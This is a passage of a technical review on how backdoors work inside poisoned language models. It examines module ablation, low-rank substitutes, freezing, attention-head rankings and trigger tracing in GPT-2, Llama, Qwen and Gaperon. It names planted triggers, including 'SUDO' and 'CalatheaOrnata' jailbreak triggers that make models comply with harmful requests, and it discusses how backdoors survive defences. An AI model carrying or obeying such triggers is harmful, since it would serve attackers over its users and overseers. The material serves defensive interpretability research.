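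Lamparth and Reuel attributed this mainly to disruption, but they saw a hint that the first and third MLPs were important. The numbers do not really support that hint. Those two MLPs were the only modules whose replacement left any negativity (0.03 and 0.01), so replacing them had slightly less effect than replacing any other module. Differences this small are probably not evidence for or against their importance.

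The choice of score may have made matters worse. On average, only 2.3 of the top ten words were negative to begin with, so a modest shift towards positive words could push all of them off the list. Once the score reaches zero it cannot fall further, so a module that barely matters can look the same as one that matters a lot. A logit difference between negative and positive words might have ranked the modules. The three zeros from mean ablation are ambiguous for the same reason.

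### Replacing an MLP with a few directions

If a module really carries the backdoor, a simple substitute that imitates the relevant part of its output should bring the backdoor back. Lamparth and Reuel built such substitutes with a method they call PCP ablation, short for principal component projection. It has four steps:

1. Record the module's outputs on a set of inputs that includes triggered ones, and subtract their average.
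2. Find the principal components of these outputs. The first is the unit vector along which the outputs vary most, and each further one captures the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Keep a small number r of these vectors, `a_1` to `a_r`.
4. Replace the module with the function below and tune the scaling factors `σ_i`.

`f(h) = Σ_i σ_i (a_i · h) a_i`

Here `h` is the hidden state entering the module. Each term takes the component of `h` along one direction `a_i`, scales it by `σ_i`, and writes the result back along the same direction. The substitute is a single matrix, `A = Σ_i σ_i a_i a_iᵀ`, of rank at most r.

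For an invented example in two dimensions with r = 1, suppose a module outputs (4, 5) on triggered inputs and (1, 1) on control inputs, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. The average is (2.5, 3), so the centred outputs are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). These lie on one line, so the first principal component is the unit vector along it, `a` = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose the hidden state entering the module is (2, 1) in the triggered run. Its component along `a` is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With σ = 2.5, the substitute writes 2.5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If the hidden state in the control run is (0.8, −0.6), its component along `a` is zero and the substitute writes nothing. The difference between the two runs is (3, 4), the same as with the original module. The substitute omits only the constant (1, 1) that the module added in both runs.

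The scaling factor σ can determine whether the backdoor fires. If later layers favour negative words whenever the second coordinate of the residual stream exceeds 3, the backdoor fires in the triggered run at σ = 2.5, where that coordinate is 1 + 4 = 5, but not at σ = 1, where it is only 2.6. Changing σ does not affect the control run.

The example also shows a limitation of the method. The substitute reads the module's input using directions taken from its outputs. An actual MLP can detect one pattern and write a different one, while the substitute can only amplify or reverse what the hidden state already contains. If the triggered hidden state had been (1.6, −1.2), its component along `a` would have been zero, and no value of σ could have started the backdoor. PCP ablation therefore works only if the embeddings or an earlier module has already given the trigger a component along the right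 direction.

### What the substitutes restored

In the two-sentiment toy model, a rank-1 substitute for the first MLP, the third MLP or both reproduced the original negativity of 0.35 after the trigger. In the three-sentiment model, rank 2 was enough to keep it at 0.23 or 0.24. The responses to other word pairs also stayed close to the original, although replacing the first MLP lowered the negativity after a positive and a negative word from 1.00 to 0.86.

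The exact matches are less impressive than they look because an automatic search chose the scaling factors to produce them. In the two-sentiment model with one MLP replaced, the search adjusted one number to match scores for five kinds of input. When Lamparth and Reuel later varied that number between 0.6 and 1.1 times its fitted value for the first MLP, the four scores without the trigger stayed at exactly 0 or 1, and only the triggered score moved, from 0.00 to 0.42. Within that range, the search was therefore fitting one number to one score. The more informative result is that a single direction was enough to turn the response to the trigger up or down while the other responses stayed the same.

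The directions were not always specific to the backdoor. In the three-sentiment model, multiplying the two fitted factors by −1.2 and 0.5 raised the negativity after a positive word and the trigger to 0.41, but reduced the negativity after two negative words from 0.98 to 0.08. The edited model produced negative words almost only after the trigger, so the same two directions had also been helping it continue ordinary negative text.

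Lamparth and Reuel checked whether the scaling factors in a PCP ablation would control the triggered negativity whichever module was replaced. They replaced the layer-2 attention module with a rank-4 substitute and changed its scaling factors by half, which moved the triggered negativity only from 0.23 to 0.30 or 0.26. This is some evidence that the MLP result depends on the MLP itself rather than on PCP ablation in general. A closer comparison would replace the same MLP with a random direction and tune its scaling factor just as carefully.

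Replacing the first MLP also raised the validation loss in the two-sentiment model from 5.46 to 6.25. The loss at the start of training had been 7.97, so the replacement undid nearly a third of the improvement from training. Replacing the third MLP did not raise the loss, but that is where it is least surprising for a low-rank substitute to work, because the third MLP sits directly before the unembedding.

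The method worked much less well in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 with their means lowered the ASR from 0.29 in the unedited model to 0.12. Rank-2 substitutes for both MLPs raised it to 0.19, recovering about 41% of the loss. Other scaling factors lowered the ASR to 0.07, below the level from mean ablation.

The validation loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34 with mean ablation and to 3.35 with the stronger substitutes, a perplexity about 10% higher than the original. The substitutes restored part of the backdoor but none of the lost language ability. Lamparth and Reuel also found that replacing more than two MLPs with linear substitutes was not feasible. A few directions could therefore adjust the strength of this backdoor but did not fully reproduce it. Further tests of the activations are needed to determine whether such a result supports a single backdoor direction.

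### Whether the trigger's embedding has to change

The first evidence for the embeddings' role is a plot of the toy model's hidden states after layer 1. Lamparth and Reuel chose the two axes to show the differences between ordinary sentiments, then added the states for inputs with the trigger. Although the trigger is a positive word, these states formed a separate cluster, which did not appear in a model without the backdoor. However, Lamparth and Reuel recorded the states after the first MLP, so the cluster could come from the embedding, from the first attention and MLP modules, or from all of them.

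They also tried to create a weak version of the backdoor in an unmodified GPT-2 Medium by replacing the same two MLPs. The ASR rose from 0.00 to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also altered the trigger's embeddings. The increase is consistent with the replacement MLPs only being able to amplify an existing component, but it is tiny, and 0.06 is only about a fifth of the ASR in the model that learned the backdoor from data.

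Studies of other models suggest that a backdoor can use the embeddings but doesn't have to. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older text-classification model, on poisoned film reviews. The trigger words' embeddings moved almost 0.1 further than other words' embeddings when they trained only the embeddings, but only 0.01 further when they trained all the weights. Training apparently stores much less of the association in the embeddings when it can change other weights too.

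*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes a more direct test that swapped the embedding layers of a clean and a backdoored BERT. The results suggested that the backdoor was in the layers above the embeddings. The attack had mostly changed those layers, so the result may be specific to that attack.

The clearest counterexample is *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium and the similarly sized SmolLM2-360M without changing their embeddings. A trigger phrase makes these models agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests, and the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered prompt. The original embeddings were evidently enough for the other layers to recognise the phrase.

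Jiang and colleagues did suppress backdoors through the embeddings. They overwrote the most altered values in suspicious embeddings with those of a blank padding token, then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The ASR for inserted-word and inserted-sentence triggers fell below 10%. This shows that the backdoor needs the trigger's embeddings as input, as any backdoor does, wherever the rest of its mechanism lies.

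### Freezing weights during training

Unlike ablation, freezing tests whether a backdoor can form without changes to a given module. The experimenter holds the module's weights fixed while the rest of the model trains on the poisoned data, then measures how strong a backdoor the model learns. If the backdoor can form only in that module, none should appear.

In the toy models, a backdoor formed even with all the MLPs frozen, but it took 50% more training and its negativity was 60% lower. The strongest backdoors came from models with trainable MLPs, especially when Lamparth and Reuel froze everything except the embeddings and the first MLP. They concluded that the backdoor needs attention, but that the attention weights can stay as they were before poisoning. This makes sense because the trigger is the last word of the test input, so the signal is already at the position that predicts the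 next word.

In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.29 to 0.10. Freezing the layer-2 MLP alone reduced it to 0.14. But freezing a single MLP much later in the model worked just as well, with an ASR of 0.14 for layer 13 and 0.12 for layers 16 and 22. The validation loss was practically the same in every case.

Mean ablation had found no significant effect for any of those three late layers. Lamparth and Reuel explain the discrepancy by the fact that freezing a module changes the whole course of training, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. That is plausible, but it means freezing can't confirm where the original backdoor was. If freezing almost any MLP halves the ASR, the drop may only reflect slower learning of a weak backdoor over three passes through the data. The toy models did learn the backdoor more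 slowly with constrained MLPs, and training the frozen GPT-2 models for longer would show whether they eventually reach the same ASR as the unfrozen ones.

Khilar's results make freezing look less promising as a defence. When the embeddings and the first six layers were frozen, the remaining layers of both models still learned the backdoor, with an ASR of about 1.00. The poisoning rate was 12.5%, about four times that of Lamparth and Reuel, which may partly explain the difference. Still, a backdoor can form in the later layers, even if training usually puts it in the early ones.

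### Later tests of the early-MLP finding

Lamparth and Reuel wrote that their results still needed checking on stronger backdoors and larger models. They also expected the results not to apply to backdoors that an attacker creates by editing weights directly. Later work supports their claim about depth better than their claim about module type.

Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger representation in three sizes of Gaperon forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In a 24-layer model, that range would correspond to about layers 2 to 6, where Lamparth and Reuel found their four important MLPs. But Lasnier and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so their result is evidence for early layers but not specifically for MLPs. *Setting the Trap* (2023) reports that a classifier could detect triggers from the lowest layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, although this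 shows only that the information is present.

Khilar tested the role of the early layers by restoring weights to their values before fine-tuning. No block of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor behaviour. To remove it, Khilar had to restore the bottom 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. This suggests the backdoor is roughly in the early part of the network, but is so redundant that a search for one or two crucial MLPs would probably fail. This redundancy may also explain why removing two MLPs from GPT-2 Medium left an ASR of 0.12.

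Khilar also had a method for guessing trigger tokens from changes in the early weights. Restoring all the weights it uses left the ASR at 0.97, but the method skips every other layer, so many of the learned changes stayed in place. Still, the weights that are most useful for identifying a trigger are not necessarily the ones that must be restored to remove it.

A much smaller edit was more effective. Khilar used a rank-one projection to stop layers 0 to 5 from responding to the top-ranked token's direction. Across 17 backdoored models, the mean ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and accuracy on prompts without the trigger fell from 0.87 to 0.82. The same edit with a random token lowered the ASR to 0.65, so part of the effect was not specific to the top-ranked token.

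This result doesn't prove that the early layers contain a rank-one mechanism. In a comparison on six other triggers, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit, with a mean ASR of 0.05 for deletion and 0.10 for the edit. The projection probably works in a similar way, by preventing the early layers from detecting the token. A low-rank edit can therefore block a mechanism that is spread over many layers.

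The evidence for the claim about MLPs is more mixed. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 63% of the effect to the MLP in the last layer. Bulut also found signs of a backdoor near the output, in versions of the 18-layer Gemma 3 270M that respond to a trigger by writing code that contacts the wrong web host. In one version, the planted part of the host name stood out in the weight changes of layers 11 to 17, counting from 0, and in the output of the last MLP. Like the logit lens, Bulut's method looks for recognisable words, so it would tend to miss an early MLP that only detects the trigger.

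These findings about late MLPs need not contradict those about early MLPs in GPT-2, because recognising a trigger and producing the planted output are different steps. It is harder to explain why Lamparth and Reuel found no significant effect for any module after layer 8, since something has to turn the signal into toxic words. The late layers of GPT-2 Medium may all contribute to this step, so that no single module is essential. Lamparth and Reuel ablated one module at a time, so they could not have detected this.

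Two studies of defences place backdoors later still, although neither tests this cleanly. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) examined a backdoor in Gemma-2B that activates when someone compresses the model's weights to a lower precision. Correcting the last six of its 18 layers suppressed the backdoor most, but the researchers had extended the range of correction strengths for those layers. *Plato's Form* (2026) scores each layer by comparing its part of one vector with a prototype, treats the layers above a sharp rise in the score as the likely site of the backdoor, and protects the layers below from editing. This similarity score doesn't show which layers cause the behaviour, and if Khilar's results carry over, protecting the early layers could leave much of the mechanism in place.

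Other evidence suggests that attention deserves more weight than Lamparth and Reuel gave it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that forcing a single head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens reduced the ASR by 38 to 60%, depending on the trigger. The best single-MLP ablation in GPT-2 Medium reduced it by 55%, from 0.29 to 0.13. A whole attention module contains many heads, and the rise in negativity after some of the toy-model ablations suggests that some heads may work against the backdoor while others support it. Replacing the entire module could then hide an important head's effect, which is a good reason to test heads separately.

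## Ranking attention heads by their causal effect

Yu and colleagues tested about a thousand heads in each model, one at a time. They scored each head by how much its typical output on triggered prompts raises the probability of the planted reply when inserted on a prompt without the trigger. They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor stopped working. Their main claim is that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, which their table supports in two of the six cases they tested.

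### From head outputs to a ranking

The method, Backdoor Attention Head Attribution, has five steps:

1. Run the backdoored model on 96 triggered prompts. For each head j in layer i, average its output at the last position. Call this average `ā_ij`.
2. Take a prompt x without the trigger and compute the probability of the planted reply y'.
3. Run x again, replacing one head's output with `ā_ij`. Because the attention output `a_i` is the sum of its heads' outputs, this only means subtracting the head's current output and adding the average: `a_i ← a_i − a_ij + ā_ij`.
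4. Compute the head's score, which Yu and colleagues call its causal indirect effect (CIE). Average it over 1,000 prompts and rank the heads.
5. On triggered prompts, set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and measure the ASR.

The score in step 4 is

`CIE_ij(x) = P(y' | x, a_ij = ā_ij)^(1/n) − P(y' | x)^(1/n)`

where n is the number of tokens in the planted reply. For Llama, with 1,024 heads, the ranking takes over a million patched passes.

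Steps 1 to 4 test whether a head's output can push the model towards the planted reply, which is a weak form of sufficiency. Only step 5 tests necessity. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later paper on locating safety-related circuits, blurs this distinction when it summarises the method. It gives the score as

`P(y' | x') − P(y' | x', a_ij = 0)`

averaged over triggered prompts x'. That is an ablation score, and it can rank the same heads very differently. Suppose that either of two heads can bring the complete trigger signal to the last position, and that the planted reply has a probability of 0.95 with the signal and 0.01 without it. For a one-token reply, each head scores 0.94 by the original formula. By the restated one, each scores zero, because the other head still delivers the signal.

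The ranking also covers only what heads write at the last position. If a head combines "Current", "year" and "2024" at the start of the prompt, this doesn't raise its rank, even if everything later depends on it.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu and colleagues trained three backdoors into each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One is the refusal backdoor described earlier. In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request makes the model comply. The label backdoor changes how the model sorts news articles. A few lines of Shakespeare, placed partly before the instruction and partly after the article, make the model label a sports story "World".

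They trained for 16 passes through the data using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a low-rank matrix to add to each one. The added matrices had rank 16 and covered every attention and MLP projection. The embeddings didn't change, so these backdoors, like Khilar's, work with the original ones. The rank limit applies to each matrix separately, and each model has about 200 of them, seven per layer, so a mechanism could still use many directions.

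### What happened when the top heads were zeroed

The table gives the ASR in percent after zeroing the top-ranked heads, with the relative reduction at 32 heads in the last column.

| Model and backdoor | No heads | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 100.00 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 90% |
| Llama, refusal | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 30% |
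| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 95% |
| Qwen, label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 67% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100.00 | 100.00 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 9% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 31% |

Only the label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama reach a 90% reduction, and the label backdoor does so narrowly. If the reduction were measured in percentage points, only one of the six cases would reach 90, because the jailbreak ASR fell by 72 points. The average reduction across all six is 54%. The 32 heads make up 3.1% of Llama's total but 4.1% of Qwen's, which has 28 layers of 28 heads. Yu and colleagues repeat the headline claim unchanged in the abstract of the ICML version and don't say which models or backdoors it applies to.

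The figures for the label backdoor also rest on few examples. Yu and colleagues sampled 256 triggered prompts, but only sports articles count towards this ASR. All the label percentages are multiples of 1/62, so there were probably 62 such articles. The 9.68% would then be 6 of 62 articles, and a difference of a few articles could move the result across the 90% line.

Yu and colleagues write that the ASR falls consistently as they remove more heads, but this holds for Llama and not for Qwen. Qwen's refusal ASR rose from 82.42% with 16 heads removed to 90.62% with 32 removed, an increase of 21 refusals out of 256 prompts. Heads 17 to 32 may include some that suppressed the refusal, but the rise could also be specific to one training run, since an independent replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, got 74.22% with 32 heads removed on new prompts.

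The significance of a fall in ASR depends on how a damaged model would score. In the label case, any answer other than "World" counts as a failed attack, so nonsense lowers ASR. Nonsense also lowers the refusal score. For the jailbreak backdoor, nonsense raises ASR, because any reply without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success. The drop to 3.52% in Llama therefore can't come from incoherent output. The model must have gone back to refusing harmful requests, as it does without the trigger. It could still have started refusing everything, and running the same ablation on harmless requests would test for that.

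The ablation table has no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Yu and colleagues made one for the backdoor vector they built from the same 32 heads, but not for zeroing. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop in the label cases, for example, depends on which 32 heads are zeroed.

### Substitutes or partners

In four of the six cases, removing the top-ranked head changed the ASR by less than two percentage points. This seems to fit the view that the heads are redundant better than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that they require "essential coordination". If the backdoor needed every one of these heads, removing any of them would break it. A backdoor that still works without its eight highest-ranked heads has other heads that can produce the same effect.

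In the Llama label backdoor, for example, removing the top 8 heads lowered the ASR by only 5 points, and removing the next 8 lowered it by another 66. The second drop could be larger even if all the heads mattered equally. If 40 heads each added 0.04 to a signal, and the model gave the planted label whenever the total exceeded 1, the total would be 1.6 with all the heads, 1.28 without the first 8, and 0.96 without the first 16. The attack would fail only after the second removal, and removing any other 16 heads would have the same effect. Testing whether heads 9 to 16 are special would require removing them while leaving the first 8 in place.

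With Llama's jailbreak backdoor, by contrast, removing one head lowered the ASR from 75.78% to 60.94%, and removing a second lowered it to 42.58%. Individual heads seem to matter here, and this is the study's best evidence that the ranking can identify them. However, this was the weaker of Llama's backdoors before any heads were removed, so it may have had less spare signal to make up for a missing head.

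### Why a high-scoring head may not be needed

The two tests gave very different results for the refusal backdoor in Llama. Yu and colleagues identified a head in layer 30 whose average triggered output raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. But after they zeroed the 16 highest-ranked heads, the model still gave the exact refusal on 98.44% of triggered prompts.

Part of the explanation is that a rise of 0.20 on this score can reflect only a small change in behaviour. In the earlier example of a ten-token refusal, a first-token probability of 0.0001 gave a score of about 0.40. A score of 0.60 requires a first-token probability of only about 0.006, so the model would still begin the refusal less than once in a hundred attempts.

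The head's position matters too. Llama has 32 layers, so a head in layer 30 has few later layers to influence. It probably helps to produce the words of the refusal rather than to recognise the trigger. Similarly, when Lasnier and colleagues inserted average head outputs into Gaperon-8B, three of the heads that stood out for the French trigger were in layers 27 and 30, although the trigger representation forms in the first quarter of the model. Inserting such a head's output adds the results of earlier computation, but other heads and MLPs may already supply those results on a real triggered prompt.

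Refusals in Llama-2-7B-chat follow the same pattern even without a backdoor. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi describes a set of heads whose outputs were enough to make the model refuse. Zeroing these heads on harmful prompts did not stop the refusals, and neither did replacing their outputs with those from harmless prompts, so the heads did not appear to be necessary. Yu and colleagues planted their refusal backdoor in the same model, and the planted sentence is one that a chat model might produce anyway. Some of the high-scoring heads may therefore promote refusals regardless of the cause.

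Only attention can move information between positions, so some heads must carry the trigger signal. Qwen still refuses on 90.62% of triggered prompts without its top 32 heads, so the other 752 must include enough heads to carry it. The failed ablation shows that the ranking missed some of the heads involved, not that the backdoor bypasses attention.

The method scores each head alone, so it misses heads that work only in combination. Searching for a set of heads rather than ranking them individually could help. *SafeSeek* describes an existing algorithm, Sahara, that does this for ordinary refusals. Sahara adds heads to a set step by step, each time looking for the largest combined effect of removing them. It would find partners that the insertion score misses, but it too can stall when two heads are perfect substitutes, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

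### Unusual attention patterns

Other studies look for backdoor heads by examining where heads attend. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "attention focus drifting" heads, which direct much of their attention to the trigger tokens. Average attention to those tokens was much higher in backdoored models than in clean ones. In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2026), Das, Chen and Bhuyan report a similar shift in encoder models, the family that includes BERT. The trigger token dominated both the attention weights and the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token.

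*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that triggers make certain heads attend from token to token in a highly consistent way, across several models and settings. Some of that consistency would appear without a backdoor. If every prompt to a model like Llama starts with "Current year: 2024", the attention weights among those tokens are identical on every prompt, because the text that varies comes after them. The consistency is therefore informative only when compared with that of a clean model, or of a different phrase in the same place.

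Even a real difference in attention doesn't show that a head contributes to the backdoor, because the head's output also depends on the vectors it reads. For example, a head might give the trigger 90% of its attention but read a vector of length 0.1 there, which adds a vector of length 0.09 to its output. Another head might give the trigger only 10% of its attention but read a vector of length 5, which adds one of length 0.5. The second head looks much less suspicious on a map of attention weights, but the trigger adds over five times as much to its output. Later layers may also make no use of either head's output.

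A head can carry the trigger signal without attending to the trigger. If an earlier head has copied the signal to another position, a later head can read it from there.

Some backdoors don't have a trigger token for heads to attend to. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that activates when the input exceeds a certain length. The researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates each token's contribution by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For an ordinary backdoor with the trigger "cf", the contributions concentrated on "cf". For the length trigger, they spread over the tokens around and after the length limit, with no particular word standing out. The researchers treat this analysis as correlational and use it only to choose which interventions to run next. It seems right to use attention maps the same way.

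### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

Another problem is that much of the attention evidence comes from comparing two models. *Mechanistic exploration of backdoored large language model attention patterns* (Baker and Babu-Saheer, 2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. According to Lasnier and colleagues, it found that the backdoor changed attention mainly in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison does not separate the circuitry that processes the trigger from other changes that poisoning makes to the model.

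Fine-tuning on poisoned data can change how a model attends to any prompt, for instance because it learns the format of the new examples. Some of these changes will appear on triggered prompts even though they are unrelated to the trigger. Training the clean model on the same examples without the poison removes part of the problem, but the two models still learn from different replies.

Measuring both models with and without the real trigger gives a better estimate. Suppose a head in the poisoned model puts 0.50 of its attention on the real trigger and 0.30 on a fake phrase in the same place, while in the clean model it puts 0.25 and 0.20 on them. The two models differ by 0.25 on the real trigger and by 0.10 on the fake phrase, so only 0.15 is specific to the combination of poisoning and trigger.

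Lasnier and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing real triggers with fake ones within one poisoned model. This comparison can't show what the poisoning changed, which is useful for detecting poisoned models, but it is cleaner for finding the heads that respond to a trigger. The late-layer changes in Qwen2.5-3B are therefore weak evidence about where that model processes its trigger.

### Flattening one head's attention

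*Backdoor Collapse* changes the attention pattern of one head at a time by multiplying its query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, by a very small number. The head then gives equal weight to every position it can attend to, so at the 100th position each gets a weight of 1/100. The head still moves information between positions, but it can no longer give the trigger more weight than other tokens. Five of the researchers also worked on the head-ranking study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

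They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year 2024", which in this case made the model put "Aha" before its answer to a sentiment question. In layer 18, the most sensitive layer, flattening a single head reduced the ASR by 40% on average. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect for the same base model, where zeroing the top-ranked head never reduced the ASR by more than about 5%.

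The effects for this trigger vary surprisingly little between heads, from 39.8% to 43.2%. The study's upper figure of 60% comes from a different trigger, which the researchers added later. Heads in the same layer usually do different things, so one would expect some to matter a lot and others hardly at all. Near-identical effects suggest a common cause, such as a group of prompts on which almost any disturbance to that layer stops the backdoor.

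Flattening may also disturb the model more than zeroing does. A head with nothing relevant to read often puts most of its attention on the first token and adds very little to the residual stream. Once its attention is uniform, it adds a mixture of everything in the prompt. Qwen's heads also share key matrices in groups of seven, so if the researchers scaled a shared matrix, they changed seven heads at once.

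A second experiment used a Llama-2 model trained on human preference ratings that an attacker had poisoned, so that the word "CalatheaOrnata" made it comply with harmful requests. Flattening a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced the ASR by 97%, averaged over the heads in the layer, compared with only 19 to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. Key sharing can't explain these results, because each head in this model has its own key matrix. As with the other jailbreak backdoor, gibberish would have counted as a successful attack, so the model must have started using refusal phrases again.

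An average of 97% means that nearly every head in those two layers had this effect. The experiment is good evidence that layers 5 and 11 are sensitive, but it doesn't identify particular heads. It also provides little evidence about whether the effect is specific to the backdoor, because *Backdoor Collapse* doesn't report accuracy on normal prompts for the models with flattened heads.

The sensitive layers moved when the researchers trained the models further. As a defence, they planted two new backdoors with a harmless reply, "What can I say", and the original trigger then produced that reply too. In Qwen, the most sensitive layer for the original trigger shifted from 18 to 4. In the Llama-2 model, the effect of flattening a head in layer 5 fell from 97% to 22%, while in layer 7 it rose from 19% to 96%. Since the reply had changed, the new layers may belong to the new behaviour rather than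 the old backdoor. Either way, anyone editing a backdoor through its heads would have to locate them again after each round of fine-tuning.

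## Tracing the trigger across token positions and layers

Ranking heads by what they write at the last position doesn't show how the trigger signal got there. Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal through the layers of Gaperon-8B and describe three phases. Attention heads in early layers gather the trigger tokens into the last position, the signal stays there through the middle layers, and the last MLP turns it into a preference for French words. The evidence for the first and third phases is fairly direct, but the second is harder to interpret, mainly because of a claim about directions.

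### The Gaperon models and their triggers

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) presented three French-English models from Inria, a French research institute, with about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Later papers call the smallest one 1B. Godey and colleagues planted two language-switching backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. According to Antoun and colleagues, the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches English output to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German.

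The poisoned examples switch languages mid-sentence. Lasnier and colleagues reprint one in which an English sentence about software has "large volumes" just before the trigger and "de données" just after it. The model therefore learns to produce French immediately after the last trigger token.

There were 25,600 such examples for each language, and each appeared once in training. Gaperon-8B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so a French example appeared roughly once every 156 million tokens. The French trigger still switched the language 98.9% of the time on 1,000 new documents.

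### Why a language switch is easy to measure

Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for studying a harmless backdoor. Training a model to produce harmful text when triggered can also affect how it behaves without the trigger, and harmful text is hard to score precisely. A switch from English to French can be scored with a logit difference, which needs only the next token.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German because researchers can measure the switch during pretraining without fine-tuning the model first. It contrasts this with a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is a collapse of the output rather than a shift towards a specific target. The difference matters for tracing a circuit because an intervention that merely breaks the model may also produce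 gibberish, but it is unlikely to produce fluent text in the target language.

The model also has to be good at the target language. According to Inria's model card, *Gaperon-1125-8B*, French made up 24 to 39% of the training tokens, depending on the phase, so the backdoor only has to select an ability the model already has. Kulumba and colleagues argue that their circuit could serve as a template because any triggered behaviour involves detecting the trigger, carrying a signal and redirecting the output. That seems reasonable for the first two steps, but the third probably depends more on what the output is.

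### Phase one: gathering the trigger into the last position

In the test prompts, the nine-token trigger comes at the end of an English text, so its last token is at the last position in the prompt. To find the layer at which the trigger signal reaches that position, Kulumba and colleagues replaced all nine trigger embeddings with noise, then restored the residual stream at the last position one layer at a time. They used 100 prompts, with five draws of noise for each.

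Restoring the vector at layer 0, the first layer, left the logit difference at about −1.0. Restoring it at later layers raised the difference along an S-shaped curve, which was steepest at layers 4 and 5 and reached about +5.5 at layer 31, the last layer. The researchers conclude from this curve that the model assembles the signal in layers 3 to 7.

They also restored all nine trigger positions at once, which recovered about 100% of the effect even at layer 0. This is a useful check on the code, but the result follows from the set-up, because the text before the trigger is the same in both runs and restoring every later position recreates the triggered run exactly.

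The S-shape suggests that several layers contribute, since a single decisive head would produce a sudden step. The small effects of individual heads in layers 3 to 6 support this, with even the strongest, head 24 in layer 5, recovering only about 3%. Ten heads at 3% each would total 30% at most, so the 20 to 25% reported for the top ten looks like a sum of separate results, though the paper doesn't make this clear. Patching all ten together could recover considerably more if the heads reinforce one another. The gathering is clearly distributed, but these percentages don't establish how many heads are needed to reproduce it.

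The heads in layers 3 to 6 may also depend on computation in earlier layers. In another experiment, Kulumba and colleagues set the keys and values of the trigger tokens to zero in chosen layers. Keys determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies, so heads in those layers could no longer read anything from the trigger. Doing this in layer 0 alone kept the logit difference strongly negative. Perhaps heads in layer 0 start joining the pieces of each Latin word, and the later heads then collect the results. The model may instead be sensitive to any damage this early. Doing the same to nine ordinary tokens in layer 0 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

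### What word order reveals about the gathering

The trigger mostly still works when its three words are rearranged, and the full results from Kulumba and colleagues give some indication of how the heads combine the words. In the table, A, B and C are the words in their original order. The last column gives the number of pairs (A before B, A before C, B before C) that keep their original order.

| Word order | Switches to French | Pairs in original order |
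|---|---|---|
| A B C | 98.9% | 3 |
| A C B | 96.2% | 2 |
| B A C | 96.6% | 2 |
| C A B | 96.4% | 1 |
| B C A | 96.4% | 1 |
| C B A | 69.8% | 0 |

Shuffling all nine tokens had a much larger effect. The median logit difference was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts without any trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues infer a two-level process. Early heads combine the tokens of each word, which requires the tokens to be in the right order. Other heads then add the three word signals together at the last position. Since addition gives the same result in any order, the order of the words hardly matters.

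Simple addition doesn't explain why a complete reversal works so much less well than the other orders. One suggested explanation is that reversal puts the words in positions that don't match the ones later heads respond to. Alternatively, some heads may respond to pairs of words in the right order. The reversal is the only arrangement in which no pair keeps its original order, and one correctly ordered pair seems to be enough for a success rate of 96%. This explanation is still incomplete, because the reversed trigger works about 70% of the time.

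It is also unclear whether the model needs all three words. Every tested order contains all three, so the same results could arise if any two were enough. Leaving out one word at a time would test this.

In layers 3 to 6, the last position attends mostly to the last four trigger tokens, with peak attention weights of 0.10 to 0.12. When the tokens are shuffled, the attention is diffuse. The last four trigger tokens are the end of the second word and all of the third, so information about the first word may reach the last position through one of them instead of directly.

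The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced responds to a small set of phrases, since the trigger's word order can vary. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* defines near-trigger accuracy as the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not switch. If the four rearrangements with 96% success count as similar triggers, Gaperon-8B's near-trigger accuracy on them is less than 4%.

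### How early the signal forms in other models

Lasnier and colleagues located the same step in all three sizes of Gaperon by patching the residual stream at each layer and each trigger position. Their results differ between the models, with an overall range of 7.5 to 25% of depth. The success rates in the table come from Godey and colleagues.

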